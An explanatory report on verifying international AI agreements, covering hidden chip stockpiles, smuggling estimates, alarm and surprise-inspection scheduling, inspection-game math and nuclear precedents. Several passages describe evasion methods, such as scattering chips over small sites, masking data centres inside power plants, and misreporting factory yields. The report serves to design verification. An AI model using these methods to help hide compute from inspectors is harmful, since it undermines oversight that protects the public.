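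Informants are more likely to expose larger sites because more people know about them. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each person who knows about a site has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, and that they decide independently. A site known to 50 people would then have a 39 percent chance of being exposed that year, and one known to 500 would have a 99 percent chance. The decisions are unlikely to be independent, however, because a government that threatens informants' families could silence nearly everyone at once.

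Operators sometimes reveal their chips through careless security. In 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 B300 chips in the network of the state-owned China Telecom, through Nvidia monitoring software that outsiders could reach. At the table's rate, these chips draw only about 54 kilowatts, far too little for a satellite to detect. Lava could not determine where the chips were, and a password might have kept Lava from finding them.

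### Small, scattered and shared sites

Someone hiding 100,000 accelerators could split them among 100 sites with 1,000 each. Every site would be too small for satellites to detect reliably, but the operator would need 100 buildings, more staff and many more deliveries.

The sites would also have to exchange data to train one large model. For a model with 100 billion parameters, they might send 200 gigabytes of updates at each step. That would take about 160 seconds over a 10-gigabit connection, or less than two seconds with hundredfold compression. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such methods to make small sites more useful to cheats. They also expect better algorithms to reduce the number of chips needed to build a dangerous model, so inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters. One treaty proposal they review would monitor clusters of 16 or more H100s. Two servers could hold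 16 H100s and would draw about 27 kilowatts in total.

A cheat could instead hide chips in a commercial data centre. These buildings already have cooling towers and a large electricity connection, so 1,000 extra chips would hardly change their appearance. To find the chips, inspectors would need permission to enter and carry out the kind of search for unlisted chips that Baker proposes.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined cheat might be able to hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, though hiding the larger number would be difficult. They acknowledge that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the published ones. They think tracking new chips from the factory would eventually make the search easier, because inspectors would only need to find chips that were already hidden when an agreement began.

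### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

The most detailed public estimate is Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 H100 equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI averaged two calculations, one based on chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other on sales inside China.

For the first calculation, Epoch AI listed 12 alleged cases from indictments and news investigations, covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. It then adjusted for allegations that may be false and for undetected smuggling. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about nine-tenths of the listed computing power, and the allegations against Megaspeed are much weaker. Epoch AI quotes a report that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 accelerators and that Nvidia later counted about 86,000. Because both figures are for accelerators, the gap of 50,000 is unlikely to come from confusing chips with servers. Epoch AI's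 model still includes the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

The estimate depends most on the assumed detection rate. If investigators know of 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total could be anywhere from 125,000 to a million under Epoch AI's range of rates. Epoch AI's middle assumption is about 25 percent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, but chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than either. Its median estimate is 530,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

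For the second, Epoch AI multiplied the number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. For example, 75 sellers with sales of 2,000 chips each would sell 150,000. Epoch AI assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips go through such sellers, so the total would be about 183,000. It estimates that there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, and that each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips. This calculation gives a median of 700,000 H100 equivalents smuggled through 2025, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

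Epoch AI took this method from CNAS and estimated 169,000 physical chips for 2024 alone, not far above CNAS's 140,000. CNAS (2025) also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Several brokers may have advertised the same servers, or servers they did not have.

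C4ADS counted only chips it could find in documents. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Trade data from 2023 to 2025 included 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million in total, that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. At the universities' average price of about $30,000 a chip, those shipments would contain roughly 440 chips. Together, the two groups are about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 physical chips.

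Both figures could be right, since C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the total. Most smugglers have no reason to name the chips in a public record. The trade data may also be less representative than 50 shipments suggest. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, one Hong Kong company traded chips worth $8.7 million on a single day in March 2025, which would be about 65 percent of the shipments' total value. The same article treats Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports as chips that went to China. C4ADS gives that sum as everything Megaspeed imported from 2022 to 2025, and the sum isn't evidence that any of those imports were diverted.

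The figure of 115,000 chips in western China originally came from plans for 39 data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai. Bloomberg reviewed investment approvals, tenders and company filings for these centres in July 2025 and found that they intended to use Nvidia H100s and H200s. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025) reports that by June at least seven were under construction or had won contracts to provide computing. The Decoder's *Bloomberg* notes that the project documents did not explain how the companies would get the chips. At the time, US officials estimated that only about 25,000 restricted chips had reached China. By October 2026, according to Engadget, officials believed China had obtained at least 115,000, though not necessarily for these data centres.

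Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and says recent court cases involved less than half of 1 percent of controlled products. That share excludes smuggling that never reached court, which is most of what Epoch AI tries to estimate. Half of 1 percent is also not trivial, since it would be 100,000 chips if 20 million accelerators are in use.

Satellites could check only part of the western Chinese plans. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that about 70 percent of the chips, or 80,500, were meant for one compound near Yiwu in Xinjiang. They would need about 136 megawatts, enough to make the site easy to find. If the other 34,500 were spread evenly over 38 sites, each site would have about 900 chips and draw 1.5 megawatts, making it too small for satellites to detect reliably. Even at Yiwu, an image couldn't show who made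 the chips inside. Huawei's large AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, for example, uses Huawei's own chips.

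## How should alarms and surprise inspections be combined?

Automated monitoring can cover every declared site every day, but it will often raise alarms about honest operators. Inspectors can settle most doubts by visiting in person, but they can visit only a few sites. A verifying body therefore has to decide which alarms justify a visit, how soon inspectors should arrive, and how many visits to make when no alarm has been raised.

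### From routine data to a penalty

Suppose an operator has sent 500 accelerators, in 63 servers, to another country, and would need about a week to fly them back, clear customs and reinstall them. Inspectors would have less than a week to arrive once the operator learns that it is under suspicion. The table gives one possible timetable, with illustrative values. No export rule sets these deadlines.

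| Step | What triggers it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Routine data | Nothing; it runs all the time | Operator files arrivals and departures daily; chips send signed replies daily |
| Automated alarm | Many chips silent for two days, a rack drawing too little power, or records that disagree | Same day |
| Request for explanation | No declared repair, sale or shutdown accounts for the alarm | Operator answers within 24 hours |
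| Remote check | The answer is late, or documents from outside the site don't support it | Live video and new signed replies within another 24 hours |
| Unannounced visit | The remote check fails, or a random draw selects the site | Inspectors at the gate within 72 hours and inside within two |
| Penalty | Inspectors confirm that chips are missing, or the operator refuses entry | New shipments stop at once; fines and blacklisting follow a hearing |

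The three steps from the request to the visit take at most five days, which leaves two days to spare. BIS gives a foreign government 60 days to allow a requested check, and by then the servers could have been back for seven weeks.

The IAEA plans its inspections around a different deadline, its estimate of how long a state would need to turn diverted material into metal parts for a bomb. This is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's glossary. Chip inspectors would also want to arrive before a forbidden training run finishes, but such a run may take months, so the week needed to return the chips is usually the tighter limit.

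Routine data makes a late visit less of a problem. If the chips return on the fourth day, the verifying body still has a record of the days when they didn't respond, and the operator has to explain where they were. But if the alarm suggests replicas or borrowed chips, inspectors should visit without first asking for an explanation, which would only warn the operator. They should do the same if replies using one chip's identity come from two places.

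The remote check can clear up simple misunderstandings, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that operators can stage video inspections, perhaps with AI-generated footage. Using video to decide whether a visit is urgent is therefore safer than using it to close a serious case. Delays should also count against the operator. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2025) explains that the longer it cannot verify declared stocks, the greater the risk that it cannot give assurance about them.

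### Most alarms are false

Suppose 200 sites are under monitoring and two of them are diverting chips. The alarm catches 80 percent of diverters and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest sites. On average:

guilty sites flagged = 2 × 0.80 = 1.6

honest sites flagged = 198 × 0.05 = 9.9

The alarm flags 11 or 12 sites, of which one or two are diverting chips. A flagged site therefore has only a 14 percent chance of being a diverter, so penalties based on the alarm alone would mostly fall on honest operators. The alarm is still useful for choosing which sites to inspect. Visiting every flagged site takes about 12 visits and reaches 1.6 diverters on average, while 20 random visits would reach 0.2.

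Questions and remote checks before a visit can raise the chance that it is to a diverter. Suppose that together they clear nine in ten honest sites, but also wrongly clear one in ten diverters. About one honest site and 1.4 diverters would remain, so a visit would have a 59 percent chance of being to a diverter. However, the share of diverters who get a visit would fall from 80 to 72 percent.

The number of false alarms also depends on how often the alarm runs. If it wrongly flags 5 percent of honest sites each week, it will produce about 515 false alarms a year. If the errors are independent from week to week, 93 percent of honest sites will have at least one. The IAEA generally sets the false-alarm probability at around 1 percent in its statistical tests of nuclear accounts. The same weekly rate here would produce about 103 false alarms a year. The verifying body could reduce the number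 by waiting for a signal to persist, but this would give a cheat more time.

Some visits must remain random because diverters may learn what sets off the alarm and avoid it. If both diverters do so, inspectors will find nothing at flagged sites, but 20 random visits would still have a 19 percent chance of reaching at least one of the two. Random visits also show how much the alarm misses, though this takes many visits. If 20 random visits find nothing, inspectors can be 95 percent confident only that no more than about 14 percent of sites are diverting chips. A verifying body that can make 20 visits might use 12 for flagged sites and choose the other eight sites at random.

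### Arriving while the chips are away

A visit to the right site can still fall on the wrong day. If a site lacks its chips for 30 days a year, a visit on a random day has an 8 percent chance of falling in that period. For r independent visits:

chance of hitting the window = 1 − (1 − 30/365)^r

With four visits, the chance that at least one falls within the window is about 29 percent. With 12 visits it is about 64 percent, and a 95 percent chance would take 35 visits. Inspectors who arrive during the window still have to examine enough chips to notice the loss.

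*Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) applies the same formula to uranium enrichment plants. In its example, an operator needs 19 days to produce a significant quantity of undeclared low-enriched uranium, and inspectors need 13 random visits a year for a 50 percent chance of arriving during that time. The paper excludes the 14 days of the annual stocktaking, because an operator would not cheat when it knew inspectors would be there.

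If the operator gets a week's notice of each visit and can return the chips within a week, inspectors have no chance of catching the diversion, whether they come four times or 40. If returning the chips takes ten days, a week's notice only lets the operator call off a diversion that hasn't begun. This rules out detection in the first seven days of the 30-day window, and 12 visits have about a 54 percent chance of at least one falling in the remaining 23 days. An operator with replicas in storage might need only a few hours' notice to put them in place.

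Inspectors are more likely to detect that chips were missing if the evidence lasts after the chips return. If a broken seal or a gap in the logs remains visible for 90 days after the return, the window for detection grows from 30 days to 120. At least one of four visits then falls within the window 80 percent of the time, a higher detection rate than 12 visits achieve if the evidence disappears when the chips return.

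### How notice leaks out

An inspector may need a visa, and applying for one warns the host government even if the inspector tells nobody else about the trip. The IAEA's guide to receiving inspectors describes other ways a state or operator can learn of a visit. States must consent to each inspector, the agency typically sends a letter or email before an inspection, and sites often need time to arrange escorts and safety staff. If a state impedes inspections by repeatedly refusing inspectors, the matter goes to the agency's board.

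For chip inspections, a host government could approve a large pool of inspectors in advance and give them all multiple-entry visas. Nobody could then tell from the paperwork who would travel or when. Sites could keep an escort on call, and inspectors could complete the data centre's security training before they were needed.

The time between inspectors reaching the gate and entering the halls also matters. At enrichment plants, operators have agreed to admit inspectors to the most sensitive areas within two hours. BWXT proposed to make every effort to admit them within one hour during working hours and two at other times, according to documents from the US nuclear regulator (NRC). An operator couldn't fly servers back in two hours, but could change some labels. Boyer and colleagues suggest cameras that inspectors can switch on when they announce themselves. At a data centre, the verifying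 body could also demand a signed reply from every chip at that moment.

### The nuclear inspectors' test

In 1993 the IAEA tested short-notice random inspections at a Westinghouse plant in South Carolina that made reactor fuel. *Short Notice Random Inspections* explains that the approach appealed to the agency because its duties were growing while its budget was barely growing. Inspectors made eight unannounced visits in six months, usually coming straight from Canada, where the agency had a regional office.

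*Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification* (Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues, 1994) gives three conditions for drawing conclusions about a whole period from a few such inspections. Every item must be available for selection at some point. The operator must declare what each item contains before it knows which ones inspectors will check, and it must not alter an item between the selection and the check.

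To meet the second condition, Westinghouse staff entered each day's changes into a computer inside a sealed metal box and could not edit an entry afterwards. A data centre could similarly file the serial numbers of arriving and departing chips every day, whether or not inspectors were coming.

The test showed that the method was practical, but it did not show how often the method would catch cheating. Inspectors took about three hours on average after arriving to identify the fuel assemblies they would check. A data centre could probably supply its list sooner, but inspectors would still have to find the right racks. The IAEA's records sometimes differed from the plant's because items were moving, some were inaccessible and some data were wrong.

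The hardest part was keeping items in place, because any fuel assembly that leaves between visits escapes inspection. The plant was supposed to wait at least seven days, later reduced to four, between making an assembly and packing it. It did not keep to this because of its production needs, and over the whole test it packed about 20 percent of the assemblies within four days.

More frequent visits allow a shorter holding time. For an enrichment plant, Boyer and colleagues propose holding times of 32 days with six visits a year, 20 days with 10 visits, 14 days with 14 visits and 11 days with 18 visits. They recommend 10 to 14 visits as a compromise between the inspectors' travel and the operator's delays. A holding period should disrupt a data centre less than it would a factory, because a server can keep working while it waits to leave.

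Gulf News' *UN starts stricter checks after Iran boosts nuclear enrichment* reports that an unannounced inspection of Iran's Fordow nuclear site in January 2023 found modifications that Iran should have reported. The inspectors could compare what they saw with a declared design, as chip inspectors could with daily lists if operators filed them.

### When the operator counts the visits

An operator that knows inspectors come exactly four times a year can wait for the fourth visit and then move its chips. If inspectors choose four of the 12 months at random, they will leave out December in two years out of three, and in those years the operator will have at least one month at the end when it could cheat without risk.

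The theory of inspection games looks for schedules that leave a cheat less to gain. It grew out of arms control problems in the 1960s and now has uses in accounting, insurance and environmental monitoring, according to Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*. In a later paper, von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, considers an inspector with m visits left for the next n periods, and an operator that sees every visit. The best probability of inspecting in the current period is:

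p = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m)

Here s(n, m) is the sum of C(n, i) × b^(m − i) for every i from 0 to m, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i objects out of n. The penalty for getting caught is b times the reward for a successful violation. If the penalty equals the reward, b is 1, s(12, 4) is 794 and s(11, 3) is 232, so the chance of a visit in January should be 232/794, or 29 percent. Choosing four months uniformly at random would make it 33 percent.

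The inspector recalculates the probability each month from the visits and months that remain. This tends to save visits for later in the year, and it lowers from 67 to 42 percent the chance that the operator will get a month it knows is safe.

With many sites to cover, the verifying body can avoid the problem by giving no site a fixed quota. Each day, it could give every site the same 4-in-365 chance of a visit, regardless of earlier visits, so an operator couldn't predict its next visit by counting those it had already had. In a typical year, about four of the 200 sites would get no visit. The total number of visits would still be close to 800, usually within about 60, so the inspectors' workload would be fairly steady.

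The verifying body should publish these odds but keep the dates secret. In von Stengel's model, an operator that knows the inspector is committed to the random schedule obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain. Ideally, an inspection scheme induces legal behaviour in this way, according to Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*. A simple condition for deterrence is:

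detection probability × penalty > (1 − detection probability) × gain

If an operator expects to make $5 million from a diversion and has a 29 percent chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed about $12 million to deter it. At 64 percent, about $2.8 million is enough. Neither penalty would deter a shell company with no assets, so sellers need to check such buyers before delivery.

Von Stengel's model also assumes that an inspector who arrives during a violation always detects it. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes models that allow for missed violations and false alarms. These models fit chip inspections better when replica chips are a risk.

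### Checks that fail together

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* argues for combining imperfect checks like slices of Swiss cheese, so that one covers the holes in another. This works only if the holes are in different places. Suppose an auditor looks for missing chips in the inventory, the job logs and the door records, and that these checks miss a diversion 30, 40 and 50 percent of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is:

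0.30 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.06

Together they would detect the diversion 94 percent of the time. But if one administrator can edit all three sets of records and make them agree, all three checks fail at once. Suppose half of the sites that divert chips have such an insider. The chance of missing a diversion becomes:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.53

Detection falls from 94 percent to 47 percent. Adding a fourth check that catches 64 percent of diversions raises it to 81 percent if the insider can't influence that check, but only to 49 percent if the insider also controls the new records. Twelve surprise visits a year could provide the larger improvement for a diversion lasting 30 days, if inspectors recognise the loss and the insider doesn't learn when the visits will happen.

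A single trick can also defeat checks run by different organisations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* mentions placing a data centre inside a power plant to mask its energy use. The plant's heat could also hide the data centre from infrared satellites, so a clean result from both checks would be weaker evidence than clean results from two independent checks. Before multiplying miss rates, the verifying body should look for any one person, bribe or building that could defeat more than one check.

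False alarms can also share a cause. Suppose three independent alarms each catch 80 percent of diverters and wrongly flag 5 percent of honest sites. If inspectors visit whenever any alarm goes off, they will catch 99 percent of diverters but also visit 14 percent of honest sites. If they require at least two alarms, they will still catch 90 percent of diverters and visit only 0.7 percent of honest sites. However, a faulty software update might set off all three at an honest site. Inspectors should ask whether the alarms rely on the same network, clock or database before treating their agreement as strong evidence.

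### More visits or better sensors?

If a visit with 59 checks costs about $18,000, as assumed earlier, visiting each of 200 sites four times a year would cost $14.4 million and require 47 inspectors. Twelve visits a year to each site would require 142 inspectors and cost $43.2 million, nearly a tenth of the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for all of BIS's work in fiscal 2027, according to Avellar and Grunewald. They think even that budget would leave the agency short of resources, and they recommend on-site inspections mainly for high-risk exports.

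Baker is more optimistic about a treaty. His rough calculations suggest that inspecting AI chips in data centres would burden states about as much as the nuclear inspections they already accept, or less, counting both the expense and the interruptions to the sites.

Sensors look cheaper than extra inspections for detecting short absences. IAPS estimates that the servers for a worldwide delay-based location check would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Suppose the check catches 80 percent of diversions, and whether it misses one is independent of whether inspectors do. The check and four random visits a year would together catch about 86 percent of 30-day diversions for at most $27 million, excluding the cost of following up alarms. Twelve random visits a year without the check would catch 64 percent for $43 million. The 86 and 64 percent figures assume that an inspector who arrives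 during a diversion finds it.

The comparison depends on the false-alarm rate. If all 515 false alarms a year led to visits, the visits would add $9.3 million in costs. Better sensors that lowered the weekly rate from 5 percent to 1 percent would save about $7.4 million, so they would be worth buying if they cost less than that. But if questions and remote checks already cleared nine in ten false alarms, the sensors would save only about $0.7 million, and it would make sense to improve the screening first and spend what was left on random visits.

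## Could these checks work between states that distrust each other?

A company that diverts chips has to keep its records consistent with those of an electricity supplier, a carrier and a customs office that it doesn't control, but a government may control all three. A government also issues the inspectors' visas, commands the police who would have to open a locked hall, and can order data-centre staff to keep quiet. If the state is cheating, the same officials may have prepared the inventory, the power bills and the customs file that an auditor compares.

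Some evidence would still be outside a government's control. Foreign suppliers have their own sales records, satellites can observe sites without the government's permission, and inspectors can bring their own meters. Refusing to cooperate would also count against a state, as it would against a company. But a verifying body can't stop a government from expelling inspectors. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

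Even a state that obeys the rules may want to keep inspectors away, because they could be spies. An inspector who knows where a military's chips are could pass on a list of targets, and one who sees inside the machines might steal an AI model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) calls this the transparency-security tradeoff and gives the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN weapons inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would learn how his security forces worked. The Washington Post reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq.

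### Four proposals

*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, by Akash Wasil and three co-authors, is the earliest of the four main proposals. It sorts ten methods by the consent they need. A state can use five of them without another state's consent, including satellite images, customs data and informants. Three require permission to enter data centres, chip factories or AI companies, and two require agreed rules about chip design.

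*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how soon each method could be ready. Harack and colleagues, an Oxford-led group, ask which kinds of agreement states could verify.

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the US research institute RAND, propose six layers of checks. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, devices that tap the connections between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying by national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance without the others.

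| Proposal | What it assumes | What could start soonest | What would take longer | What remains if chip security fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Verification methods for international AI agreements* | A state is hiding data centres or training runs | Satellites, customs data and informants | Chips that report their own location or misuse | Inspections and intelligence |
| Scher and Thiergart | A state may spend billions of dollars on cheating | A chip register and inspections, in under a year | Secure location checks on chips, at least two years; devices beside the chips, two to three years | Inspectors, cameras and slow connections between groups of chips |
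| Baker and colleagues | Chipmakers, cloud companies and users may all help the state to cheat | Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Taps, sensors and secure chips, once researchers solve a list of open problems | Taps, sensors and people |
| Harack and colleagues | Small sites can train a model together, algorithms improve fast, and rules cover secret military uses | Checks that rely on staff | Rules on data-centre computing, after up to five years of serious effort | Network equipment that both sides have inspected |

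The time estimates are expert judgements about equipment that mostly doesn't exist yet, and they differ in what they include. Harack and colleagues think that devices outside the chips might take only several months to design, build and install. Scher and Thiergart allow one to two years for development and another for production and fitting, but their device includes an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone opens it.

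Agreement between the proposals is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share authors. Scher also worked on the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage worked on both that report and the RAND paper.

### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker and colleagues say inspectors must verify that the computing a state has declared follows the rules, and that the state has no large amount of undeclared computing. For declared computing, inspectors check that the operator ran the jobs it reported and that those jobs were allowed. Undeclared computing could be an extra job at a declared site or a whole hidden site.

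A state that wants to cheat will choose the violation that is hardest to detect. Suppose inspectors would catch a false report about a declared job 95 percent of the time, an extra job at a declared site 90 percent of the time, and a hidden site 20 percent of the time. The state would build a hidden site, so the system's chance of detecting the violation would be about 20 percent, and better sensors at the declared sites would not change that.

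To rule out hidden sites, the technical layers rely on tracking chips from the factory or on building chips and servers that block forbidden jobs. Both methods work only for chips that come from an inspected factory or that inspectors find later. A state that makes its own chips, as China does, could try to hide some from inspectors.

Suppose a state-owned factory processes 5,000 silicon wafers a month, each with room for 60 large chips, for a total of 300,000 chips. Half of them work, but the factory reports that only 45 percent do. It can then hide 15,000 working chips a month, or 180,000 a year, by recording them as scrap. Inspectors would have to count the rejects as well as the finished chips to notice, because the factory would report 165,000 rejects a month but have only 150,000.

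Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it. Scher and Thiergart propose similar monitoring for chip factories. Chips are much easier to smuggle out than missiles, so inspectors would also need counts from inside the factory. A secret factory would be harder to hide than smuggled chips, because it would need rare lithography machines, which print the circuits. Scher and Thiergart think tracking these machines could probably prevent secret production for years.

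State control of a factory also weakens attestation. A manufacturer that takes orders from the state under inspection could keep copies of its chips' secret keys and use them to answer checks in place of chips that are somewhere else. A state that buys foreign chips worries instead that the maker has hidden something in them. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can check the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

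### If the chips can't be trusted

Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a state. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke the security of an Intel component that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 newly discovered vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's main hardware security technologies in 2024. A high count is partly a sign of careful testing, and finding a vulnerability can lead to a fix. But flaws in the hardware itself usually can't be fixed after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

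Taps and sensors avoid some of this problem because manufacturers can build them separately, from simpler parts, and add them to existing servers. Covering 20 million accelerators, at eight to a server, would still take 2.5 million server-level devices. If a two-person crew could fit 20 a day for 250 days a year, 500 crews would finish in a year. That is feasible for an industry that already installs the servers, but the crews would need access to every site. The best taps would also have to read the traffic between individual chips, which often runs through proprietary parts that the chipmaker would have to redesign.

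Scher and Thiergart propose giving inspectors more access where the technology is missing. If inspectors can't trust a chip's location report, they can count the chips, watch the doors and leave cameras in the halls. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, has a stricter fallback. If inspectors can't establish that chips are being used within the rules, the state must switch them off, and inspectors or approved equipment must keep confirming that they are off. Checking that a chip is off is much easier than checking what a running chip is doing, but at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, switching off 10,000 accelerators costs $720,000 a day.

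The layers that depend on people need no new hardware. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models, so a secret project of that size would have many potential informants. Baker and colleagues suggest regular meetings between staff and inspectors, which would make it harder for a state to stop whistleblowers from reaching inspectors. A state could respond by using a small, carefully watched team and having AI systems do more of the work.

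### Checking a job without seeing it

Under an existing inspection practice called managed access, a host may hide sensitive things as long as the inspectors can still answer the question they came to settle. At a data centre, the host could cover customers' names, turn off screens, escort the inspectors everywhere and keep their phones at the gate. The inspectors would still choose which racks to open. If the host said one locked cage was too sensitive to enter, it would have to offer other evidence, such as a power reading showing that the cage couldn't contain many running chips.

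Both sides need to trust the measuring devices. The inspectors worry that the host will make a sensor give false readings, and the host worries that the sensor contains a transmitter. Baker and colleagues suggest using a simple, published design and having both sides watch the devices being made and take apart a random sample of them.

Random sampling protects the host less well than it protects the inspectors. Suppose the two sides make 1,059 sensors and the host takes apart 59. If 5 percent contain a transmitter, the host has about a 95 percent chance of finding one. If only one sensor does, the chance is under 6 percent, and a single transmitter may be enough for spying. So the host also has to control what leaves the building, for example by keeping the sensors off every outside network and letting inspectors take away only an agreed amount of data.

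Inspectors could use sealed records to check a computing job. The operator combines the job's code, its data and saved copies of the model with a random number, calculates a hash of the whole, and gives the inspectors only the hash, from which they can't work out the files. If they later need to check the job, the operator has to produce files that give the same hash, so it can't substitute an innocent job afterwards. A matching hash doesn't prove that the original files were genuine, so the inspectors also need evidence from the chips or network equipment that the job really ran.

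Harack and colleagues propose that the operator open the files only in a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. In a similar design from Baker and colleagues, the inspectors supply the computers and the host controls the room around them, searching people as they leave and blocking radio signals. The computers rerun random pieces of the job and report whether the results match the original ones. As with missing chips, checking 59 pieces would probably expose a run in which 5 percent of the pieces are false. If the run has 10,000 equal pieces, checking 59 takes about 0.6 percent of the original computing.

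The host can limit leaks by letting only a pass or a fail out of the room. One such answer a day would reveal at most 365 bits a year. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, has 8 trillion bits, so stealing it this way would take about 22 billion years. But an encryption key often has only 256 bits and could leak within a year, so the host would have to make sure that no files in the room contained one.

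Parts of these checks already work between cooperating parties. The UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, using security features in existing chips. The pilot did not involve a hostile state with physical access to the hardware. Researchers still need to solve the problems with network taps and server enclosures and develop reliable tests for faked training records. Funding has been scarce. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants for one leading family of devices in 2024, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for related hardware.

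### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and accounted for all the uranium Iraq had declared. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on uranium enrichment in undeclared buildings, some of them on the same site. Inspectors had routine access mainly to places with declared nuclear material, so they could confirm the declared uranium without learning what was happening in other buildings. They uncovered the programme only after the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers.

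The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. States that accept it must also declare uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to enter any building on a nuclear site, with as little as two hours' notice if they are already there. They can visit other places to resolve questions, and take swabs to look for traces of nuclear material. The protocol is voluntary, and more than 140 states have brought it into force. Iran applied it provisionally but stopped in 2021.

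An equivalent for chips would require states to declare their chip factories, packaging plants and makers of high-speed network switches, and to give inspectors access to buildings that supposedly contain no chips. But inspectors could not swab for traces of chips as they do for nuclear material. In 2003 the IAEA found particles of enriched uranium at an Iranian workshop, even though Iran had renovated it before allowing samples. A state that removed 500 accelerators from a hall would leave no such residue. Inspectors might find unused cooling pipes or heavy power cables, but an ordinary data centre could have these too.

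Private companies own most AI chips and use them for ordinary business, which makes inspections more disruptive than at a military site. Scher and Thiergart suggest moving chips into fewer buildings, where companies could still own and use them. This would reduce the inspectors' work, but an enemy would need to hit fewer buildings to destroy the chips.

Chips also lose their usefulness much faster than plutonium, which remains usable in weapons for many decades. Assuming new chips double in speed every two years, a hidden stock of 100,000 would match only 25,000 new ones after four years. If an agreement tracked every new chip, hidden old ones would therefore matter less over time, unless better algorithms made up for their lower speed.

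### Is it feasible?

One of the sceptics' best arguments is that better algorithms could shorten a secret training run so much that inspectors might not have time to find it. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^27 calculations. By Shavit's figures, which assume chips running near full speed, a run of that size would take about 31,400 H100s running for a year. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined cheat might hide the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. With 10,000, the run would take more than three years, which would give inspectors time to find the site. But if better algorithms cut the computing needed to a third each year, then after two years the same 10,000 chips could produce an equally capable model in about four months. With 100,000 chips, the original run would take less than four months even without better algorithms.

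Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit can last. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems while states prepare defences against what those systems can do. They say states could gain more time by restricting chip production. This is a reasonable answer for an agreement that lasts several years, but it doesn't help a state that wants a permanent ban and can't find its rival's hidden chips.

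Sceptics can also point to a pessimistic reading of arms control history, which Harack and colleagues acknowledge, in which states have never placed significant limits on an important military technology that had no substitute. Nuclear treaties restrained the superpowers somewhat but left them with huge arsenals. States banned biological weapons without formal verification, partly because the great powers thought secret violations would not seriously threaten them. The great powers are unlikely to be as relaxed about AI. The 1987 missile treaty is a more hopeful precedent. Harack and colleagues say new ways of checking missiles helped make it possible.

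Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many agreements even if they needed them very soon, while Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable for now. Much of the difference comes from how much access they expect. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments are frightened enough to admit inspectors and cameras, and to shut down some chips if necessary. Harack and colleagues want a system that could cover secret military work without exposing it. Counting chips and limiting the largest civilian training runs therefore look achievable much sooner than checking what military computers are doing.

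For military chips, Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centres in containers. Inspectors would check a container and fit it with monitoring equipment, and the host would then move it to a secret location. The secrecy would protect the site from attack, but inspectors would have to give up location checks and rely entirely on the equipment inside. Anyone who defeated that equipment could work without risking a surprise inspection.

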